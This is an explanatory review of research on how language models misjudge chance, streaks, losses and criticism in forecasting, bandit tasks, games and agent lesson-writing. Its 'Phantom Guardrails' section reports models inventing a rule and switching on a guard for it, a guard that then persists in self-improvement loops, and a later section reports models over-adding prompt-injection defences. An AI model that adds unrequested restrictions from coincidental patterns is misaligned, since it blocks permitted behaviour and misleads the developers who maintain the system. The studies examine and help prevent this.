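In the 2024 study, the models also wrote headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about spurious correlations, a task closer to everyday use. Writing as a journalist, GPT-4o-Mini claimed or suggested a cause in 35% of its headlines, Gemini in 29% and Claude in 17.5%. Earlier research had found such exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. GPT-4o-Mini wrote causal headlines slightly more often when the abstract included a warning that correlation does not imply causation than when it used causal language.

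### Streaks

After a fair coin lands heads five times in a row, someone who commits the gambler's fallacy thinks tails is now more likely, while someone who believes in a hot hand expects the streak to continue. These mistakes go in opposite directions, so testers should report them separately, because a model that makes each one half the time can look unbiased on average.

Large models already answered the textbook question about coin flips correctly in 2024. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B a hundred times each for the probability of tails after a head, and every answer was right. But the question was easy, because the prompt stated that the coin was unbiased and mentioned only one previous head, so there was no streak to mislead the model.

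In another experiment, Bini and colleagues showed six models a chart of 40 past values and asked them to forecast the next ones. Each value was a fixed fraction of the previous value plus random noise. When that fraction is zero, past values don't help predict the next one, so this case tests whether a model finds a pattern where none exists. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the next value about as well as the data allowed. The smaller GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overestimated how much of each value would carry over to the next, especially when the true fraction was low.

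The larger models made the same mistake when forecasting five steps ahead. They also made it on next-step forecasts when the prompt explained what kind of process had produced the values. Developers therefore can't assume that explaining how the data arise will stop a model from forecasting as if the values had momentum.

Newer models have trouble producing chance sequences. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), six models chose between two actions ten times in a row, with instructions to give each a probability of one half. When the models could see their earlier choices, five of them switched actions 80% to 99% of the time, whereas a fair coin would switch about half the time. This brought the totals close to even (Gemma 4 went from choosing one action 74% of the time to 50%), but it made each choice predictable from the last. The sixth model, Nemotron, switched only 41% of the time. In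 26 of its 48 sequences, it chose the same designated action eight or nine times out of ten, which a fair coin would do in about two or three of 48.

When the target probability was one third, Gemma 4 chose the action exactly three times in 44 of 48 ten-choice sequences. Chance would produce about 12 such sequences. The law of small numbers, the mistaken belief that short sequences should closely match long-run proportions, predicts this result. But a model could also produce it by treating the stated probability as a quota to fill, so the result may not reflect a belief about chance.

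Bets are even harder to interpret. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 in a simulated casino. When playing a person of middling wealth, the model bet about $30 on average after two or more wins in a row and $25 after losses. When playing a poor person, it hardly varied its bets. The paper interprets the higher bets as consistent with belief in a hot hand, but a player who has just won also has more money. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) tested six models on a simulated slot machine and reports that some treated winnings as separate from their original stake and took bigger risks with them. Some responses also described recent results as a hot or cold streak. Asking the model for the probability of a win before each bet would separate its beliefs about the odds from its willingness to take risks.

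A published benchmark may not contain the test its name or taxonomy suggests, so it is worth checking the questions before choosing one. *CogBias* defines both the gambler's fallacy and the hot hand in its list of biases, but its questions on judgement cover base rates, anchoring, sunk costs and the status quo, so a good score doesn't show how a model reasons about streaks.

### How a fair coin can look biased

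A tester can also find a streak effect where none exists. Suppose a model generates many short sequences of coin flips. The obvious check is to take each sequence, find the flips that come right after a head, work out what share of them are heads, and average that share over the sequences. For a fair coin, nearly everyone expects the answer to be one half. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that it is lower. With three flips, all eight possible sequences fit in a table:

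| Sequence | Flips right after a head | Share that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | undefined |
| TTH | 0 | undefined |
| THT | 1 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 1 |

Six sequences have a share, and the shares add up to 2½, so the average is 2½ ÷ 6 = 5/12. The coin is fair, and four of the eight flips that follow a head in the table are heads. The error comes from averaging by sequence, which gives the two flips in HHH the same total weight as the single flip in HTT.

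The bias shrinks in longer sequences but grows with the length of the streak. In 100 fair flips, the expected share of heads among flips that follow five heads in a row is 35%. A model that produced random flips would therefore appear to show the gambler's fallacy, and one whose flips did tend to continue streaks could appear unbiased.

In a famous 1985 study, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky concluded that basketball players do not have hot streaks and that fans only imagine them. Researchers accepted this for decades, until Miller and Sanjurjo corrected a statistical bias in the analysis and found significant evidence of streak shooting in the same data. It can therefore be reasonable to expect a player's streak to continue, though not a coin's.

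The simplest remedy is to pool the flips from all the sequences before calculating the share. The bias then vanishes as the number of sequences grows. A tester can also keep generating flips until a fixed number of them have followed a streak, or run the same analysis on simulated fair flips and use the result, instead of 50%, as the baseline. The problem does not arise if the tester writes a streak into the prompt and asks for the probability of the next flip. But an agent that analyses its own records can introduce the same bias, for instance by calculating how often each user reorders after an order and then averaging over users.

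### A guard against a rule that did not exist

In all these tests, the model gives a rating, a forecast, a headline or a choice. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chance pattern would lead a model to change an agent's software. Agents run inside a layer of ordinary code that does things such as repairing badly formatted commands and blocking forbidden actions. Some developers now use a language model to improve this layer. The model reads episodes, which are raw records of what the agent saw, did and received on each run, and proposes fixes for the failures in them.

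The agent in this experiment played a simple game on a board of 16 squares. Each prompt showed a model twelve games of four moves, with every move marked as legal or illegal, and offered four guards that the model could switch on or leave off. One repaired malformed moves, one added notes to what the agent saw, and one blocked moves off the board. The fourth blocked any "special-rule violation", but in the code it responded only to illegal castling, which the program generating the games could not produce. Wang and colleagues added castling by hand when they wanted a real violation, and a program checked whether one was present.

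Five models did twelve runs under each condition, or 60 runs in all:

| What the prompt contained | Runs that switched on the special-rule guard |
|---|---|
| A real illegal castling move | 60 of 60 |
| Legal games with no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Legal games, some with a repeated square | 15 of 60 |
| The same games, with a note that the rules are complete | 0 of 60 |
| The same games, with a neutral instruction | 0 of 60 |
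| Legal games with a shared column, a diagonal or corner squares | 0 of 180 |

The repeated square was a harmless coincidence in three to five of the twelve games. If moves fall at random on 16 squares, a third of four-move games will contain a repeat, or about four in twelve. One model nevertheless wrote that a repeat "violates the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice". The game had no such rule, and the prompt marked all those moves as legal.

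The positive control shows that the models could use the guard properly. Because the word "castle" might have given the answer away, Wang and colleagues repeated the control with an illegal move that looked ordinary. They described the guard only as handling illegal moves that were neither malformed nor off the board. The models again switched the guard on in all 60 runs.

The guard appeared in 13 of 60 runs when Wang and colleagues planted a repeated square in four of twelve games, but never when they planted a shared column, a fixed diagonal or the corner squares equally often. Many board games forbid moving to an occupied square, and chess has a rule about repeated positions, but hardly any game has a rule about diagonals of this kind. The models seem to have taken a rule from other games they knew and treated the coincidental repeat as a breach of it.

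The effect required a pattern that resembled a familiar rule, a prompt that left open whether the game had other rules, and an instruction that assumed something had gone wrong. The original instruction described the records as "failing games" and asked for guards that would remove the failures. Changing this to "logged games" and a request for whatever guards the records warranted reduced the count from 15 to zero. Keeping the original wording but adding a note that the game had no hidden rules also reduced it to zero.

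The coincidence contributed to the result, because the same instruction never produced the guard when the games had no pattern. The test is still open to the fair objection that the instruction was false. A model that is told the games failed, but sees only legal moves, might reasonably suspect a rule it hasn't been told about. However, such instructions are normal for systems built to fix failures. A developer can avoid the problem with little effort by describing the records neutrally and stating the rules in full.

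The overall rate of 25% combines very different results from different models. Glm-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 false guards in its 12 runs. Qwen3.7-max produced three, deepseek-v4-pro produced one, and the other two models produced none. When Wang and colleagues later tried three more models, only the weakest, qwen3.6-flash, switched on the guard, in 2 of 12 runs. So the 60 runs are not 60 independent observations of how language models behave. The evidence that a better instruction works also comes mostly from glm-5.1, which went from 11 false guards to none. The other four models went from 4 false guards in 48 runs to none, which could be luck. Developers should test the specific model they plan to use.

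### Why the guard stays

A useless guard is hard to remove once a system has accepted it. Wang and colleagues built a loop in which a model proposed guards over four rounds and a program scored the result by the share of games without a failure. Accepted guards were permanent. All twelve games were legal, so the score was perfect from the start and no guard could raise or lower it. A rule that accepts any change that doesn't lower the score will therefore accept the false guard as soon as a model proposes it. Removing the guard wouldn't raise the score either, so the score gives no reason to do so.

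The guard was in 1 of 60 loops after the first round and 11 of 60 after the fourth. About 5% of the loops without it gained it each round. If that continued, 64% of loops would have the guard after 20 rounds and 92% after 50.

Giving the model a neutral instruction and telling it that the score was already perfect had prevented the guard in a single proposal, but did not fully prevent it in the loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's role, since a model whose only task is to add guards is under some pressure to add one. The rate for glm-5.1 fell to 5 of 12 loops, while the rate for deepseek-v4-flash, which had never proposed the guard before, rose to 5 of 12.

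Accepting only changes that improve the score is safer, but it can still admit a false guard. In games with some real failures, this happened in 2 of 60 loops, because a model proposed the false guard together with useful ones and the loop judged them all together. A third acceptance rule required the model to cite a game in which the guard would have stopped a failure, and a program checked that the failure was there. Under this rule, the false guard entered none of 60 loops, while both useful guards entered all 60. The check depends on code that can recognise a real failure, which many systems lack. It also cannot distinguish a lasting fault from bad luck, so a lesson written after a real but chance failure would pass.

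Allowing deletions helps somewhat. In a related experiment, models removed a useless guard 88% of the time when simply asked to look at the guards again, and 94% of the time when given an accurate record of what each guard had achieved. But when the record wrongly listed a useful guard as worthless, the models deleted that guard 96% of the time, so they were following the record more than judging the guards.

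### A null test that failed

Wang and colleagues also describe a flawed null test of their own. They asked models whether to add defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads. They intended all the text to be harmless, but the models added defences in 59 of 60 runs. This looked like the project's strongest result until a review found that some of the text contained real attacks, which justified the defences.

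Because of other flaws, models still added defences in 29 of 60 runs. Words such as "password" and "transfer" appeared in innocent senses, and the program had assigned outputs to tools at random, which made some of them look suspicious. Once each output came from a plausible tool and the security words had a clearly innocent context, models added defences in 12 of 60 runs, compared with 9 of 60 for text with ordinary words. A difference that small could easily be chance. Before calling a model's response a false alarm, a tester should check whether anything in the prompts would justify it to a cautious reader.

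Varying the amount of real evidence shows whether a model misses real patterns, which a null test alone can't measure. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues planted different numbers of one kind of failure in an agent's records and counted how often eight models added the matching fix. With no such failures, the models added it in 0 of 40 runs, a perfect score on the null condition. But they added it in 20 of 40 runs with five failures and in only 25 of 40 with fifteen.

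## Measuring how far one bad outcome changes a model's choices

An agent that chooses between tools gets new evidence with every call, and has to decide how far the latest result should move its estimate of the tool. The learning rate expresses this as a number. It is the share of the gap between expected and observed result by which a learner moves its estimate. If *V* is the current estimate, *r* the new result and α the learning rate, the new estimate is

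*V*′ = *V* + α(*r* − *V*).

Suppose an agent estimates that its search tool works 90% of the time, so *V* = 0.9, and the next call fails, so *r* = 0. With α = 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, so the agent now rates the tool as more likely to fail than to work. With α = 0.05, the estimate falls only to 0.9 − 0.045 = 0.855.

The right learning rate depends on how much the agent already knows. If its estimate carries as much information as *N* observations and the tool's reliability never changes, the next observation should have a weight of 1/(*N*+1). A rate of 0.05 therefore suits an agent whose knowledge is equivalent to 19 calls, while 0.5 suits one whose knowledge is equivalent to a single call. If the tool's reliability drifts, old results become less relevant and the rate should stay higher.

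Results can vary because of noise, which should lower a learner's learning rate, or because of real change, which should raise it. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) simulated a learner that could not estimate noise. The learner attributed almost all the variation in its results to real change, and its learning rate rose with the noise instead of falling.

### Dropping an option after one failure

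The simplest way to respond to results is win-stay lose-shift, which means repeating a choice after a good result and changing it after a bad one. Suppose one tool works on 80% of calls and another on 20%. An agent that follows this rule will use the better tool 80% of the time and succeed on 68% of calls. It would succeed on 80% if it always used the better tool, even after a failure.

A win-stay lose-shift agent returns to the better tool when the worse one fails, but an agent that stores its estimates may never return. Suppose the agent with α = 0.5 also has a second tool, which it correctly rates at 0.7. One failure lowers the first tool's estimate to 0.45, so the agent switches. Because it no longer calls the first tool, it gets no new evidence about it, and the estimate stays at 0.45. With α = 0.05, the agent would switch only after five failures in a row.

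*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. An agent that overrates a tool keeps calling it and discovers the mistake, but an agent that underrates a tool stops calling it and so doesn't get the results that would correct its opinion. If 1,000 agents try a new tool that works on 80% of calls, and each drops it if the first call fails, about 200 will be left underrating the tool. The average opinion across all 1,000 will then be too low, even though every result was genuine.

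Denrell and March showed that this effect biases learners against risky and unfamiliar options in particular. Slower learning weakens the effect, but it also makes a learner stay longer with poor options. The effect depends on the learner not seeing what a rejected option would have given, and experiments on language models differ in whether they show the model those outcomes.

### Two studies with opposite results

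Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between options A and B for 100 rounds. After each round, they showed the model its payoff and what the other option would have paid. Averaged over four tasks, 78% to 91% of the models' choices were for the option that had paid more in the previous round, compared with 67% of people's choices.

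In one task, option A always paid nothing, while option B usually paid 1 but lost 10 in one round out of ten. After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided B for one round and then went back to it. B loses money on average, so they should have stopped choosing it altogether. They overreacted to the loss in the next round and then gave it too little weight.

Matching the last-winner player is weak evidence in this task, because someone who chose B every time would match it in about 90% of rounds. Another task gives stronger evidence. In each round either A paid 6 or B paid 9, with equal probability. Always choosing B is best, earning an average of 4.5 a round compared with 3.75 for following the last winner, and would match the last-winner player only half the time. When the history was an ordinary chat, both models matched that player in 100% of rounds, to the nearest percent, compared with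 58% for people.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found that language models can keep choosing the same option after most losses. They used a bandit task, in which a player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown chances of reward. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 chose 100 times between two planets that might hold gold, and were shown only the result from the planet they visited. Each condition had 200 runs. When both planets yielded gold on 25% of visits and the sampling settings allowed little randomness, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of runs, the model made 80% or more of its visits to one planet.

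The models nearly always visited planet X first, yet across runs X received only somewhat more than half of all visits. In many runs, the models must therefore have moved to Y early and stayed there, making a fixed choice based on early luck. This did no harm here, since both planets gave equal rewards, but an agent that behaved this way with real tools would miss any improvement in the tool it had stopped using.

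When X gave a reward on 75% of visits and Y on 25%, the models chose X at least 95% of the time under the same settings. But X was also the planet they tried first by habit, so the result doesn't show that they would have found the better planet if it had been Y.

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, did not produce sensible exploration. At the highest temperature, Gemini changed planet after 51% of losses in the unequal task but also after 32% of wins, which means much of its switching was unrelated to the results.

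### Why the results differ

Both studies required one-character answers, so a lack of room for reasoning can't explain the disagreement. The difference in feedback is a more likely explanation, though not a complete one. Horowitz and Plonsky's models could see that the other option had just done better, while in the other study a loss on one planet revealed nothing about the other planet. But in *Reflection-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 16 models choose between options that gave a reward 80% and 20% of the time, and most used win-stay lose-shift even though they saw only the result of the option they chose.

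| Study | Results the model saw | Usual response to a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Plonsky | Both options | Choose whatever just did better |
| Wang, Ward and Zhang | Chosen option only | Stay |
| *Reflection-Bench* | Chosen option only | Switch, in most models |

The wording of the prompt may also matter. Wang, Ward and Zhang listed past rounds in nearly identical sentences ("you went to Planet X and found nothing") and ended the prompt with the word "Planet", for the model to complete. Repeated visits to X therefore produced repeated text, which models tend to continue whether or not the visits found gold. The two studies also had no model in common, so differences between models could explain some or all of the disagreement. Testing one set of models with both kinds of feedback and both kinds of prompt would show how much each difference contributes.

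Other studies support each side. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) found that models overreacted to recent demand when repeatedly deciding how much stock to order. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), GPT agents choosing between card decks tended to turn early outcomes into clear rules and then follow them. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) reports that models learn more from better-than-expected results than from worse ones, but that the asymmetry reverses for the option they did not choose. Both effects favour staying with the current choice, so they fit the results with the planets better than those from Horowitz and Plonsky's tasks.

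Showing both payoffs reveals how heavily a model weighs the latest round, but it can't produce a hot stove effect, because the model still sees what the rejected option pays. Showing only the chosen option's payoff can produce lock-in, but it is hard to tell why the model stays. For example, it might halve its estimate of a planet after a loss and still stay there because it rates the other planet even lower.

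Wang, Ward and Zhang tried to separate the two by fitting a learning rate and a choice rule to the models' behaviour. The choice rule was

P(choose Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(*V*_Y − *V*_X))),

where a higher τ means that the model follows its estimates more strictly. The fitted learning rates were low, averaging between 0.09 and 0.22 for equal planets and 0.17 and 0.33 for unequal ones, and τ was nearly always at the maximum of 5 that the fit allowed.

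These rates are less certain than they look. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a model that values its current planet at 0.25 and the other at zero would switch planets in 22% of rounds at τ = 5, but the models switched after only 3% to 9% of losses. Something besides the estimated payoffs probably keeps them on the same planet, and Wang, Ward and Zhang suggest adding a tendency to repeat past choices to the fit. A tester can avoid much of this guesswork by asking the model how likely each option is to win, as well as which one it chooses.

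### Grudges and predictable revenge

A bad result can also come from another player. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 play this game repeatedly against an opponent that defected once and then cooperated. GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game. It became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes.

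Permanent defection was not necessarily a mistake, since defecting against someone who always cooperates earns the most points. But it lowers the defector's score if the opponent retaliates. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, used a version of the game that gives each player 65 points if both cooperate and 35 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other player gets 10.

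Suppose an opponent has defected once and nine rounds remain. If it is hostile and will always defect, cooperating once to test it loses 25 points compared with defecting. If the defection was a slip and the opponent will cooperate from now on unless provoked, cooperating throughout earns 585 points, while defecting throughout earns 380 (100 in the first round and 35 in each of the other eight). Forgiving the opponent therefore has the higher expected score if the chance of a slip is above about 11%. A single defection is seldom enough evidence to be more than about 89% sure that the opponent is hostile.

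Models showed a different fixed reaction in rock-paper-scissors. Zheng and colleagues had six models play each other, and GPT-4o and o1 responded to more than 70% of their losses with what the paper calls a downgrade, the move that their previous move beats. A model that lost with rock, for example, played scissors next. Rock loses to paper, and scissors beats paper, so the model was choosing the move that would have won the last round. This is the same last-winner rule that Horowitz and Plonsky found.

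A fixed reaction to losing is easy to exploit. One bot usually repeated its winning moves, so downgrading after a loss beat it, and the models won an average of 4.5 more rounds than it did over 50 rounds. Another bot usually downgraded after winning. After its paper beat a model's rock, the bot would play rock and the model would play scissors, so the model would lose again, and then lose the next round in the same way. The models won 6.4 fewer rounds than this bot, whereas people won 6.4 more. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, did worst, winning 20 fewer.

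*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports that favouritism based on past rounds reached its ceiling after two rounds in the models luna and terra, but was still growing after ten or more in GPT-5.1 and several others. This favouritism also extended to strangers with the same group label.

### Criticism

When a user or another model disagrees with an answer, the disagreement is evidence whose strength depends on how often the adviser is right. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to a question with two options, and an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. The odds that the model's answer is correct fall from 4:1 to 12:7, a probability of about 63%, so the model should become less confident but keep its answer. If the adviser had agreed, the model's confidence should have risen to about 90%.

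Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested such cases in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. A model answered a two-option question, received advice from another model along with that adviser's stated accuracy, and then answered again. The models gave opposing advice more weight than Bayes' rule allows, and more than they gave supporting advice. They were also less willing to change their first answer when they could see it than when it was hidden. A test that measures only how often a model changes its answer would therefore not separate its bias towards an answer it has already given from its overreaction to opposing advice.

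### Newer models

Work from late 2026 suggests that a model's beliefs can change too much while its choices change too little. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models choose experiments from seven chemistry and biology datasets. After each batch of results, another model read the tested model's reasoning and estimated which ingredients the tested model believed would be in the best candidate.

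Akke and colleagues tested the models against the martingale property, under which a Bayesian learner can't predict the direction of its next update. All five models overreacted to new data on every dataset. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones. This movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty it brought, so it was too large even allowing for how informative the first data were.

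With this method, errors in measuring a belief make even a perfectly rational learner seem to overreact, because an accidentally high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. Akke and colleagues found this bias in earlier versions of the test and corrected for it.

Despite these large swings in belief, the same models chose new experiments very close to those already in their prompts. Such a model might therefore react strongly to a failed experiment and then try something almost identical. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning texts, but telling them to explore made no difference. They explored more when the researchers removed the past results from the prompt and let the models use them only through a statistical tool, though this did not reliably improve performance.

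In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) studied how models deal with lucky results. Five models had 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates, and each measurement contained random error. The models could test a new candidate or repeat an earlier measurement. On an artificial set of candidates, two simple programs included for comparison used 24% and 38% of their measurements on repeats.

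| Model | Share of measurements spent on repeats |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% |

All five ended with a worse candidate than either program. Gemini 3.1 Pro's final pick rested on a single reading in 78% of its campaigns. In the hot stove effect, learners correct their view of an overrated option only if they keep using it. A campaign that ends with one pick leaves no later readings to correct a lucky one. When Karim and Keon replayed those campaigns and used the last round to check the three leading candidates, the model recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by picking the wrong one.

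The three models that repeated too many measurements hardly changed their behaviour when given a running summary of their readings, but they repeated far fewer when given a list of promising untried candidates. They seem to have stayed with familiar candidates because they couldn't generate good new ones. The right share of repeats also depends on how noisy the measurements are. On two sets of real protein data, the best programs hardly repeated any measurements, because one reading was usually enough to tell the top candidates apart.

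Agents that use tools can also persist with a strategy after it fails. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found that some search agents were less likely to change strategy after a history of dead ends than after an equally structured history of neutral documents, though one model, MiniMax, showed almost no effect. Testing only for overcorrection would miss this persistence.

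*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found an extreme case in six small models. When the transcript included a failed tool call and its error message, every model became more likely to write exactly the same call again. When they chose the most probable text at each step, the models reproduced the failed call word for word in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call's text in the transcript, regardless of the result. The error message sometimes made repetition less likely, but by too little to matter. The models apparently copied the call, much as they continue any repeated text. A developer could try replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong, so there is less to copy.

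### When one error should change everything

Switching after one error is sometimes right. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tested such a case with reversal learning, in which the correct answers swap without warning. The model saw one of four nonsense words and answered "left" or "right". It was rewarded for every correct answer and never for a wrong one. At each reversal, the correct answer for all four words flipped at once, so a model that had learned the answers had reason to switch all of them after one error.

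Because the feedback had no noise, an error on a word the model had already learned could only mean that the correct answers had reversed for all four words. A learner that has worked out this structure should flip all its answers after a single mistake. In sessions that showed this ability, the model's accuracy was near zero on the first word after a reversal and about 80% on the next. People in the corresponding group recovered to over 90%.

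The 80% figure should be read with caution because Zeng and Wang selected the sessions in that group for their accuracy on that next word. Only 16.2% of sessions with the original open-weight models qualified, and across all sessions those models averaged 45% on the next word, which is below chance. After further training on sequences from the same kind of task, 76.1% of sessions qualified and average accuracy rose to 77%. The study shows that a language model can learn to treat one error as proof of a change, but most of the original models did not do so reliably.

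Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, used a card-sorting task in which the rule changes after eight correct answers in a row. The feedback is always accurate, so the best strategy is to try another rule after a single error. Four of the five language models beat the human participants, and all five were more sensitive to punishment than people, as estimated by a fitted statistical model. Four also made more errors from following the old rule than random errors. Even a perfect player makes one old-rule error at every change, because the change is unannounced, so this pattern does not by itself show rigidity in a player that makes hardly any other mistakes.

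One loss is much weaker evidence of a change when the feedback is noisy. The two options in *Reflection-Bench* gave a reward 80% and 20% of the time, and these rates swapped once in 40 rounds. If a learner knows those figures and is using the better option, one loss raises the probability that the rates have swapped to only about 9%. A second consecutive loss raises it to 34% and a third to 69%. Win-stay lose-shift therefore switches two losses too early. However, the five lowest-scoring models kept choosing the old option after the swap.

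In another *Reflection-Bench* task, the winning option changed every two rounds. A learner that recognised this would sometimes switch after a win. None of the 16 models did. The win-stay lose-shift strategy gets only half the answers right in this task, however long it lasts.

How well an agent adapts to a rule change also depends on whether it has followed the rule before. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), the group of tools an agent should use changed without notice. When an earlier rule came back, Claude Opus 4.8 chose from the right group 97% of the time. When the rule was new, it did so only 34% of the time, because it used the right tools but kept adding others. With only six repetitions per condition, the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large. In a more complex game, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation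 Agents in Interactive Environments*, found that some models could relearn changed rules when asked to write regular summaries.

Even a well-designed learner can't always tell immediately whether a surprising outcome reflects a real change or a fluke. In the simulations in *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026), learning rates were almost identical when a real change occurred and when an isolated outlier did, and differed only once later observations arrived. A fair test should therefore follow the model for several rounds after the surprising outcome.

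### A short test

A developer can measure both errors with a simulated agent and two tools. Suppose the history shows that tool A worked on 90 of 100 calls and tool B on 60 of 100. The prompt says that failures are otherwise independent, but that there is a 1% chance that A has just stopped working for good. The test then continues the history in four ways:

| Condition | What happens next | Best choice afterwards |
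|---|---|---|
| Ordinary result | A works | A |
| Chance loss | A fails once, then works as before | A |
| Chance win | B works once | A |
| Real change | A fails on every call | A after one failure, B after two |

After one failure, the probability that A is broken is about 9%, and A is still clearly the better choice. After two, that probability is about one half, which brings A's expected success rate below 50% and makes B better. An agent that only averaged results would need 51 failures in a row before A's average fell below B's. No single learning rate works well for both the chance failure and the real change, so the agent must explicitly consider that the tool may have broken.

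The main results are the switch rates after a chance loss, a chance win and a real change. The developer should subtract the switch rate after an ordinary result from the first two, because some models switch at random. In the planet task, Gemini at high temperature switched after 51% of losses, which was 19 points above its rate after an ordinary result. With 100 runs per condition, two switch rates near 10% must differ by about 8 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

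The error message must be the same for a chance loss and a real change, or the model could tell them apart from the message alone. Each tool should appear first in half the runs, since models may favour the first option. The developer should run the test once with a full log and once with totals only, to see whether the model is copying its past calls. Recording the next five choices will show whether a reaction fades after one round, as it did in Horowitz and Plonsky's study. Asking for each tool's chance of success will show whether the model's estimates change along with its choices. The condition with a real change serves as a positive control, because a model that never switches tools would pass every other condition.

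## Writing a lesson from a single run

A model's reaction to a failed call normally ends with the session, because the next session starts with an empty context. To carry experience over, many developers now have a model read the record of a finished run and write a lesson, a short text meant to guide later runs. The program stores the lesson and adds it to a later run's prompt. The agent can then improve without retraining, and its developers can read what it has learned.

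Turning an episode into a lesson can also make a standing rule out of bad luck. If a tool fails once, the next run may receive a lesson on how to handle the failure, often without the episode record that would show how weak the evidence was.

### Reflexion: trying the same task again

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this method with three parts. An actor attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model writes a paragraph about what went wrong. The actor reads that paragraph before retrying the task. The program usually keeps only one to three reflections. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an agent that could retry in this way completed 130 of 134 tasks.

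In one example, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, which also had a lamp, then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt, it went to desk 1, picked up the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded. It still took the mug first, so the useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location, not the advice about the order.

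The credit assignment problem is the problem of working out which action caused a result. A label of "success" or "failure" covers the whole run, so the model has to guess which step mattered. The wrong guess did no harm here because the agent was retrying one task in an unchanged room.

The label can also be wrong. Shinn and colleagues had the agent check its code with tests it had written itself. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, 40% of the solutions that failed those tests were correct, and on another set, MBPP, 59% were. They preferred such false alarms to false passes, since the agent may notice that the test is at fault and keep its code.

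Reflecting without good evidence of a fault can make an agent perform worse. On 50 hard problems in the language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% without reflection and 68% with both tests and reflection. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests but kept the reflection, it solved only 52%. The agent couldn't tell whether its code was already right, so it kept making changes.

### ReasoningBank: different instructions for success and failure

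*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) applies lessons to new tasks, where a wrong guess about the cause can do more harm. Before each task, a program finds the most similar past task and adds the lessons from that run to the agent's instructions. After the agent attempts the new task, a model without access to the right answer judges whether the agent succeeded. The model then writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content, and the program stores them.

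The model's instructions for writing the lessons depend on the verdict. After a success, it has to analyse why the run worked and summarise strategies worth reusing. After a failure, it has to reflect on the causes and write down lessons or ways to prevent a repeat.

An instruction to explain a failure presupposes a fault. If the best available tool works 84% of the time, an agent that correctly chooses it every time will still fail in about one run in six. Each of those failures then has to be given a cause and a way to prevent it, although the agent's decision was sound. Luck determines whether the same decision leads to a lesson about what worked or about what to avoid, which builds outcome bias into the procedure. The "failing games" instruction in *Phantom Guardrails* was based on a similar assumption.

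The judging model was correct about 72.7% of the time on a set of shopping tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated better and worse judges, and the agent's success rate hardly changed as the judge's accuracy varied between 70% and 90%. In *ReasoningBank*, a blog post with the same main title as the paper, Yan and Lee (2026) therefore describe the method as quite robust to judging errors. But a perfect judge would still correctly label an unlucky run a failure. The simulation varied the accuracy of the labels, so it can't show what happens when an accurate label reflects chance.

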